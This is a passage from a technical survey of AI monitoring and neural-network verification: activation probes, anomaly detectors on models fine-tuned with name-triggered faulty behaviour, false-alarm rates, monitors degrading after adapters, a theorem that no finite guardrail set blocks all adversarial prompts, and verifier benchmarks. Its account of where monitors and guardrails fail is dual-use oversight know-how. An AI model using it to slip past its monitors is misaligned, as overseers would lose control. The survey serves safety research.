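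The width of the ranges determines how many normal inputs the monitor flags. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small devices, divides a chosen false-alarm budget among eight measured features. With a budget of 1%, each range leaves out 0.0625% of the trusted values at each of its two ends, so across all 16 ends the monitor flags at most 1% of the trusted data. A larger budget makes the ranges narrower, so the monitor flags more inputs, both normal and anomalous.

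A single range per unit can be too wide. If a unit produces values of 0 to 1 for cats and 4 to 5 for trucks, the combined range of 0 to 5 also accepts 2.5, which the unit produces for neither class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the training images of each class into groups and stores a separate set of ranges for each group. In the basic version, the score is the number of values outside the best-fitting set of ranges for the predicted class.

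Another version weights the classes by the network's predicted probabilities. Its threshold was set to catch 95% of the foreign images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it also flagged 20% of normal images when the foreign images were very different, such as handwritten digits or textures, and 34% when the foreign ones were similar photographs. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, the false-alarm rates were 22% and 66%. The basic idea works, but these rates are far too high for an automatic shutdown.

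*TRIM* (2026) monitors a network that detects objects in three dimensions, and its false-alarm rate rises sharply as it catches more failures. Its best version has a false-alarm rate of 24% when it catches half of the failures, 64% when it catches 90%, and 76% when it catches 95%.

Many activation monitors for language models are probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples of what they should detect. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests several designs on chunks of recorded sessions. One of the best caught 65.0% of the harmful chunks and flagged 1.6% of the benign ones at a strict setting, and caught 93.1% and flagged 10.8% at a looser one.

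A probe needs examples of misuse, so it may miss a kind of misuse that those examples don't include. A range monitor needs only normal data, but it detects novelty rather than harm, so it may flag a harmless request in an unusual dialect and pass a dangerous one in ordinary English.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model can give an answer that looks acceptable but has a bad reason behind it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, is meant to catch this. Researchers record what happens inside a model when it produces answers they trust, then flag later answers that it seems to produce in a different way. They don't need to understand the mechanism or predict what will trigger the unusual behaviour.

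In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted the detectors only to easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two kinds of behaviour on hard questions with new names. Each group had 16 names, because an earlier version with one name per group let a detector succeed by recognising the name.

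One of the main detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how activations vary together:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where a is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average on trusted data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the activations vary and move together. Take two activations with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1, d² is about 1.05. If one is 1 and the other −1, it is 20, because the two normally rise and fall together. A range monitor would pass both inputs, since neither value is unusual by itself.

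The detectors did well on arithmetic questions. Their average AUC was between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the model and the type of arithmetic, and the best were perfect or nearly so. The averages on other subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral, but only from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama, which is close to guessing. Llama had not properly learned the faulty behaviour on three of these subjects, so there was little to detect. It had learned the behaviour for questions about city populations and text sentiment, but the averages there were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

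The detectors also worked about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as on those where it gave a wrong one. For one of the better detectors on Mistral, the AUC was 0.84 on the first group and 0.81 on the second. An alarm therefore indicated that the model was in the unusual mode, not that its answer was wrong. Such alarms could give early warning, but they would also send many correct answers to a reviewer.

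Running several detectors side by side wouldn't help much, because those based on activations mostly gave similar results. Letting the detectors also learn from unlabelled test data raised the best average for Mistral from 0.85 to 0.94. That suits a later search through stored records, but not a system that has to catch the first bad output. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful where little is at stake but needs considerable improvement for other uses. That seems right to me only in the sense that the detectors provide real information, but nobody could have predicted from the arithmetic results how badly they would do on sentiment.

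### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day and one in a million is harmful. Suppose also that a monitor catches every harmful output and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others. Each day it would produce 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would be true. Reviewing each alarm for two minutes would take about 330 hours a day, which is full-time work for 42 people.

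In general, the share of alarms that are true is

h·r / (h·r + (1 − h)·f),

where h is the share of outputs that are harmful (the base rate), r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If one output in a thousand were harmful, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be true. On a benchmark where half of the examples are harmful, 99.9% would be. A good benchmark result is therefore compatible with an unmanageable number of false alarms in use.

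The monitors researchers have tested are much less accurate than this imaginary one. If the cyber-misuse monitor had the same error rates on the service's outputs as on its test chunks, its strict setting would give about 160,000 false alarms a day and miss three or four of the ten harmful outputs. Its looser setting would catch nine but give more than a million false alarms a day.

A common remedy is to monitor everything with a method that uses little compute, then check whatever it flags with one that uses more. If the second check removed 99% of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, reviewers would receive about 110 cases a day. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had similar results, which makes this doubtful for two monitors that use the same activations.

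Operators can also wait for an anomaly to persist before raising an alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, an alarm starts only when the detector flags three out of five consecutive time windows. If each window independently had a 0.6% chance of a false flag, three or more flags in five windows would occur about twice in a million. In practice, false flags tend to cluster because their cause lasts for a while, so waiting reduces false alarms by less than this calculation suggests. Waiting makes sense for detecting hidden training or gradual drift, but it's useless against a single harmful answer.

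### Testing continuously without accumulating false alarms

An ordinary statistical test limits the probability of a false alarm, often to 5%, but only for a single test planned in advance. As with the hourly endpoint checks, each further look at the data adds to that probability. Ten evenly spaced looks raise it from 5% to about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the number of looks is unlimited. Dividing the 5% among the looks solves this only if the operator knows in advance how many there will be.

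Anytime-valid tests solve it with a betting score, M, that starts at 1. Before each observation, the monitor chooses a bet, which sets the factor that will multiply M for each possible outcome. The bet has to be fair, meaning that the expected factor is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. In that case,

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the entire run, regardless of how long it lasts or how often anyone checks M.

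To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with one coin, play only fair or unfavourable games, and stop if they reach 20 coins. They cannot finish with more than one coin each on average, so at most one in twenty can finish with 20.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, give an example with an agent that moves along a row of cells. According to its formal model, a step to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, wind has raised the probability to 0.95. The monitor multiplies M by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. This bet is fair, because even at the highest probability the model allows, the expected factor is

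0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

In the windy world, the logarithm of M grows by an average of 0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4, or about 0.045 per step. M therefore reaches 20 after roughly 67 steps to the right.

A larger bet would multiply M by about 1.18 after a success and by 0 after a failure. It is also fair and has a higher expected factor in the windy world. But the first failed step would reduce M to 0 permanently, so the monitor could never raise an alarm afterwards.

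The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects anomalies. A monitor that always multiplies M by 1 is valid but never raises an alarm, so most of the research concerns how to choose good bets.

### Checking whether a formal model still matches reality

Many safety proofs are about a formal model of a system, which here means a mathematical description rather than a neural network. It is typically a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. An engineer might use it to prove that a robot enters an unsafe area less than 1% of the time. If the probabilities are wrong, or become wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid but does not apply to the robot.

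Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, test this assumption while the system runs. "Alignment" here means agreement between the formal model and the system, and has nothing to do with an AI's values. At each step, the formal model predicts the probability of every possible next state. The monitor observes what actually happens and scores the prediction, for example with the Brier score:

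score = Σ (predicted probability − actual result)²,

where the actual result is 1 for the state that occurs and 0 for all others. If the model gives one state a probability of 0.75 and another 0.25, the score is 0.125 when the first occurs and 1.125 when the second does. Lower scores are better.

The monitor averages the scores and puts an interval around the average. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the true expected score at every moment of the run. This guarantee requires a wider interval. In the example, if the prediction is accurate, the formula gives about ±0.078 after 1,000 observations. An ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for only a single check, would be about ±0.027.

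An average score is hard to interpret alone, because even a perfect model scores badly if the system is very random. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare two formal models on the same observations. They tested this on eight small systems from PRISM, a standard collection for probabilistic verification. When they severely corrupted a model by inverting its probabilities, the monitor identified the better model after an average of 29 to 78 observations. With slight random errors, decisions took 63 to 562 observations, and four of the 32 comparisons were still undecided after 1,000. Three of those four compared the slightly wrong model with the true one, which is the situation that gradual drift would create. Each step took only about 0.26 milliseconds, even with a million possible next states.

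Another version gives more weight to the transitions that a safety proof depends on. If the proof assumes that a system never leaves a group of safe states, one observed exit matters more than many small errors elsewhere.

Kurečka and colleagues point out that monitors which pool scores like this can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent in the windy row steps left and right equally often, and steps to the right now succeed 95% of the time and steps to the left 55%. The average is 75%, which is what the formal model predicts, so the pooled score looks normal even though both predictions are wrong.

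The proposed monitor places bets that can depend on any chosen feature, such as the agent's position, and spreads its stake over 300 betting rules because nobody knows beforehand which will work. In a row of 13 cells with an agent that usually chose to go left, it raised the alarm after about 350 steps, compared with about 1,200 for a score-based monitor and about 2,100 for one that estimated every transition separately. A monitor given the wind in advance would have needed about 130.

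They ran a larger test on 925 combinations of system, error and formal model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. In every case where the formal model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below the guaranteed 5%. Among the runs with a wrong model, they counted only those in which a reference monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-by-transition one.

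*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar test directly to a safety certificate. A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that shows the system stays out of unsafe states, provided the function meets certain conditions. A function learned by a neural network may not meet these conditions in use, so the monitor accumulates evidence that they are failing and can trigger a prepared intervention. The experiments include a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions.

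These methods suit robots, controllers and network protocols, for which engineers can write down the states and their probabilities. Nobody has a comparable formal model of a chatbot. An operator could monitor how often broad outcomes occur, such as those in RADE's drift statistic, but would again miss changes in the content of the answers.

### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails with probability p on each independent sample, the probability of n samples without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

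p ≈ 3/n.

To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million samples with no failures. If one failure turns up, the tester needs about 4.7 million samples.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor's false alarms. Yang and Wang's pedestrian monitor raised none in 100 ordinary driving scenarios, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. (This limit is slightly higher than 3/n because their interval is two-sided.) A car that braked for no reason in 3.6% of ordinary situations would be dangerous.

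The bound also assumes that all the samples come from the same model. After an update, the tester must start again unless they have a separate argument that the update has not raised the failure rate. At Composer's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, collecting 3 million samples for each checkpoint would mean judging about 167 outputs a second.

A service as large as Cursor's Tab has enough traffic to sample, but a person or an automatic judge has to assess each sample correctly. If an automatic judge recognises only half of the failures, the service needs twice as many samples with no detected failures to support the same conclusion.

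### How monitors age

An update can also stop a monitor from working properly. An activation monitor relies on what particular activations meant in the old model, and training can change those meanings. For example, if a probe detects harmful requests from one unit and an update moves that information to another unit, the probe stops working even though the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. An update can also cause a range monitor to raise false alarms. If a unit's normal values were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are now spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the old limits flag half of all normal inputs.

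Duan (2026) measured this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* with probes for harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on the original versions of two open models, with 2 and 7 billion weights, and kept the probes fixed while the models changed. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

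| Update | Share of tests with a large drop | Share with an AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Adapter applied while the model runs | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter trained on a compressed model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

An adapter did the same damage whether it was kept separate or merged into the weights. An operator who checked only the hash of the base model's file would miss a separate adapter and could keep using a monitor that no longer worked.

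The frequency of large drops also depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. They occurred in 57% of the tests for private information but only 8% of those for requests the model should refuse. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the harmfulness probe's detection rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for another small model. Light training on refusals, which is meant to make a model safer, lowered the AUC of standard probes by roughly 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, while compression alone caused no comparable loss.

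Repairing damaged probes may take fairly little work. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, most of the lost performance returned, which suggests that the information was still present but had moved. In a follow-up test, a method that realigns the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes without any newly labelled examples. These were small models and ordinary updates, so the result may not hold for a model many times larger or an update designed to defeat the monitor. Duan recommends rechecking activation monitors after every fine-tuning by default.

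### A theoretical limit on guardrails

A guardrail is a check that blocks forbidden prompts or answers, and an adversarial prompt is one written to make an AI system break its rules. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a theorem by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, and summarised it as showing that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which establishes that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

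The theorem treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. One version allows prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. The other limits prompts to the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and assumes far fewer guardrails than possible prompts.

The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs up to length n, so with unlimited prompts the statement is true for infinitely many x. Suppose the checker could confirm one of these statements. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed statement, and output its x. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about 20 binary digits when n is a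 million. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement, so the checker can never confirm it.

This shows that there are truths about forbidden prompts that no checker can establish. It gives weaker support for the claim that some forbidden prompt must get past the guardrails, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that produces it. A guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack, but it would make the system useless. So the practical conclusion also depends on the system having to answer legitimate requests, and on human language being too ambiguous for a limited set of rules to separate those from forbidden ones. Vassilev discusses this ambiguity at length, and it is probably the better reason to expect guardrails to keep failing.

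The theorem gives no method for finding a successful prompt and no estimate of how many there are or how hard they are to find. It concerns a determined attacker who may try anything, so it would apply equally to a model that never changed and has no bearing on ordinary drift. It doesn't predict how often normal requests lead to harm, whether an update will make that more frequent, or whether a monitor will detect it. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular network keeps its output below a limit for a stated set of inputs.

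Vassilev recommends that defenders constantly search for new attacks with their own testers, regularly update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks too expensive, because defenders can't make them impossible. Each guardrail update also changes the deployed system, so the operator has to measure its false-alarm rate again.

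## Proving a property of one fixed network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a particular network for every input in a stated set. Most verifiers rely on two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how both work.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

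h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Networks need a nonlinear function like this between their layers, because a stack of linear layers can compute only a linear function. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.7 for every x from 0 to 1.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does h₁. The same is true of 1 − x, and therefore of h₂. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is correct but too weak to prove the property.

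The bound is loose because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1 at once, but h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and then h₂ is 0. A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the input range in half. If x is between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the limits swap and y is again at most 1.5. The two halves cover every permitted input, which proves that y ≤ 1.7.

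The true value of y is x + (1 − x), or 1, for every input, so a bound of 1.5 is still well above the true maximum. The bound only has to be tight enough to prove the property, so the work required depends on how far the property's threshold is above the true maximum. With k equal pieces, the bound is 1 + 1/k. Proving y ≤ 1.1 therefore takes 10 pieces, and proving y ≤ 1.01 takes 100. No finite number of pieces would prove y ≤ 1, although it is true.

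Dividing each input's range into pieces soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten pieces per input, a network with five inputs has 100,000 boxes, and a network that takes a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values has 10³⁰⁷².

### Bounds that keep track of the input

Linear bound propagation describes each unit by straight-line functions of the original input instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, neither ReLU receives a negative number, so h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is exactly 1 − x. Their sum is 1, so the verifier gets the exact answer without splitting the problem into smaller ones.

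A ReLU is harder to handle when its input can be either positive or negative. If x may range from −1 to 2, both ReLUs are undecided in this way, since each receives values from −1 to 2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the usual solution, which a method known as CROWN applies throughout a network. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, two straight lines enclose its output:

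λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper lines for the two units are ⅔(x + 1) and ⅔(2 − x). They add up to 2, so y ≤ 2, whereas simple ranges would give only y ≤ 4. The limit of 2 is exact, because x = −1 gives y = 2. That input also breaks the original property, which was true for x from 0 to 1 but is false for this larger set.

The lower limit depends on λ. If both units use the same slope, the lower lines add up to λx + λ(1 − x), which is λ. A slope of 0 therefore proves that y is at least 0, and a slope of 1 proves that it is at least 1, which is again exact. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for each unit's best slope through small repeated adjustments, much as training adjusts weights.

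Errors in the bounds grow as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they divided a verifier's work between two graphics cards and had to use simple ranges for some intermediate calculations. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the new bounds differed from the originals by less than one ten-millionth with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four and by up to 792 with six. All the bounds were still correct, but a bound that is off by 792 is useless for proving almost any property.

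The same kind of arithmetic also works when the weights vary within ranges, and proofs about whole sets of weights start from this.

### Branch-and-bound

When its bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, compute new bounds for each and split any unresolved case again. This method is called branch-and-bound, and dividing the input range at 0.5 was one step of it. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on an undecided ReLU instead. In one case the unit's input is at least 0 and passes through unchanged, and in the other the input is negative and the unit outputs 0. The verifier no longer has to approximate that unit in either case.

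With x from −1 to 2, the two undecided units allow four combinations. One is impossible because x and 1 − x cannot both be negative. In the other three, y equals 1 − x (for negative x), 1 (for x from 0 to 1) or x (for x above 1), so the verifier can calculate exact limits on y.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) works through a slightly larger example with two inputs and four ReLUs. The property requires a certain quantity to be at least 0, but the first calculation shows only that it is at least −7. After four splits and a total of nine bound calculations, the verifier has proved the property in all five remaining cases. Splitting every ReLU in every branch would have produced 16 cases.

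When a bound fails to prove a property, the property may still hold, because the values that appear to violate it may exist only in the approximation. The verifier therefore runs the real network on the input that seems to cause the violation. If the output violates the property, that input is a counterexample and the verifier can stop. Otherwise it keeps splitting.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete, since it can end with "unknown", as it did when it gave y ≤ 2 in the first example. Adding branch-and-bound can make it complete, because the number of ReLU cases is finite and the verifier can find an exact answer for a case once every unit in it is decided. But even a complete verifier may not finish in time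 if the model changes often. Composer, for example, gets a new checkpoint every five hours, so the next one may arrive before the verifier finishes.

### Why the worst case is exponential

If n units are undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems can take exponential time on the hardest instances.

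The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that makes this translation with a single hidden layer. One way to build such a network is as follows:

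1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. Each clause gets one hidden unit. For "a or not b or c", the unit computes ReLU(b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. Two further units per variable detect fractions. The difference ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these differences.

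The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known program can do.

This result means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every network, but we can't use it to predict how long a particular network will take. The benchmark contains 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables. The largest have about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet four of the competing tools solved all 100 puzzles within a time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle. A single bound calculation can eliminate an enormous number of cases.

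Verification difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. A program named Relusplitter converts a network into one that gives identical outputs but has more undecided units, which makes more work for verifiers. An update to a deployed model could plausibly make a proof much slower to find by accident, even if it barely changed the model's outputs.

### What current tools can prove

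VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns none. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines, and the winning tool ran on one with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. The main track had 3,373 instances, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds.

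The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and handles thousands of cases in parallel. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Nearly a third of the instances involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, which inflates the percentage. Results vary widely between individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
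|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs from ImageNet (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 1,200 seconds | 18 of 18 |

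Verifying the aircraft networks has become much faster. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses five measurements to recommend turns to a pilot. The first attempts to verify them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every instance within two minutes, and α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds on many of them.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN solved all the VGGNet16 instances. Some of them allow only one pixel to change, which keeps most units decided. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which is about recognising objects from a moving camera, the winner solved 99 of 100 instances. The camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Most weights in the traffic-sign networks can only be −1 or 1, and no tool proved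 any property of these networks. The winner solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples.

A sound method can still give wrong answers if its program contains a bug. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from α,β-CROWN. One of the benchmarks includes hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, in order to expose false proofs. An operator relying on a certificate should therefore want a second program to check it. The organisers name this as a long-term goal, but tools don't yet have to produce proofs in a form that others can check.

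Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the limit may violate the property on one computer and not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violated the property only when the judges allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof.

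### Transformers and the distance to language models

Language models are transformers, which contain an operation that the networks in the earlier examples lack. The attention step computes how much each token should draw on the others by multiplying pairs of values that both depend on the input. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but the product of two varying numbers forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a flat plane approximates poorly.

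*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the limits on the product of two quantities, q and k. Suppose both lie between −1 and 1. The standard upper limit for their product is the plane q − k + 1. It is exact at three of the four corners, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the product is −1. A second plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner and gives 3 at the opposite one. Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point would give a much better limit, but the resulting surface is not flat, and carrying both planes through every layer would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. The paper therefore writes the smaller of two quantities A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), then applies the established straight-line bounds for ReLU.

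They tested this on 1,400 tasks with ten small transformers, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. Each task was to prove that a model's classification of a text as positive or negative would stay the same if the numbers representing certain words changed slightly. The new bounds were tighter on most tasks but took longer to compute. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach with adjustable bounds. Its method verifies many instances that earlier ones could not, and its advantage grows with the depth of the network. Despite these improvements, Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

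The transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and classify small photographs with about 60% accuracy. The property allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The competition's winner proved 123 of 200 instances. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 and got the top score on this benchmark. But the benchmark's creators had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so, as they warn, a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

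The language model Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights, more than five million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Memory alone would be an obstacle. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, verifying a layer with about 4 gigabytes of weights took almost 27 gigabytes of memory. A language model also runs once for every token it writes and feeds each token into the next run, so a proof about a complete reply would have to cover hundreds of runs in a row.

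*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A method that can only run the model and observe its outputs must, in the worst case, try every prompt. Practical proofs therefore need a set of inputs with a structure that the proof can use, such as all strings that follow a certain grammar.

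### Writing down the property

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. Engineers can usually supply one when a network's inputs and outputs have physical meanings, as in several VNN-COMP benchmarks. One requires that a network's plans for electricity supply violate the limits on voltages and power flows by no more than a set tolerance. Another requires that an estimate in a database system not fall when a certain input rises.

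For image classifiers, the most common property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a chosen example. This is easy to write as a formula, but it covers only inputs near that example and doesn't establish that the answer is correct. A classifier that labels a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every slightly altered version, is still locally robust around that photograph.

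Language is much harder to capture, even when the requirement is narrow. The safeNLP benchmark covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical questions that call for caution. Each sentence comes with misspelled and reworded versions, and a separate language model turns every version into 30 numbers. The property requires a small classifier to put every point in the smallest box containing all these results in the correct class.

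The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of those counterexamples may be harmless. An unusual rewording can also land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, not the language model that produced the 30 numbers.

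Nobody has an accepted formal statement of "does not help a user cause harm". Whether an answer helps depends on the user's intentions, what they already know and what they do afterwards, none of which appears in the model's input. The same paragraph about a virus could help a nurse or a poisoner. A developer could instead require something measurable, such as a score below 0.1 from a harm classifier on every reply. This property would be precise, but a proof of it would inherit all the classifier's mistakes.

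Properties are easier to write for a small guard that limits what a model can do, such as a cap on payments, and a guard that small can also be verified.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme combines a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This approach is attractive because the specification can refer to consequences, such as a person being injured, and not just to a network's numerical outputs.

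Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. For example, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that machines for making DNA should have to prove each sequence safe for humans, but biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, so they could not write an adequate world model. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as one method among several but would rather see researchers examine specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues more generally that proofs about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

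Omohundro replies that engineers manage without a perfect model. They build bridges using design rules with known limits on where they apply, and many bridges have stood for centuries. An engineer could write such rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and require an AI to prove that each bridge it designs follows them. No program can verify all possible software, but Omohundro answers that people only need to verify the systems they build, which they can design to be verifiable. The main aim is to protect infrastructure such as computer hardware and power grids against hostile AI, not to prove that a trained network will always behave well.

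This is a good answer for components with clear tasks. An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The answer is less convincing for a general assistant. A proof that the assistant never sets off an unknown fault in somebody else's server would need a formal description of that server, including the fault. The bridge comparison has the same weakness, because the proof shows only that a design follows the rules. Engineers trust those rules because they have long experience with bridges, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that can attempt almost any task.

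Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large to verify. The competition results support this. A related objection is that proofs about exact numbers are irrelevant to computers that round. This objection is weaker, because a verifier can widen its bounds to cover rounding errors. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, does so when it runs on ordinary processors.

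Certified training is a direct counterpart, for neural networks, to Omohundro's advice to design for verification. The developer trains a network to have tight bounds as well as correct answers. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks trained this way to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy. The table shows the narrower network's results for each size of permitted change.

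| Permitted change per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
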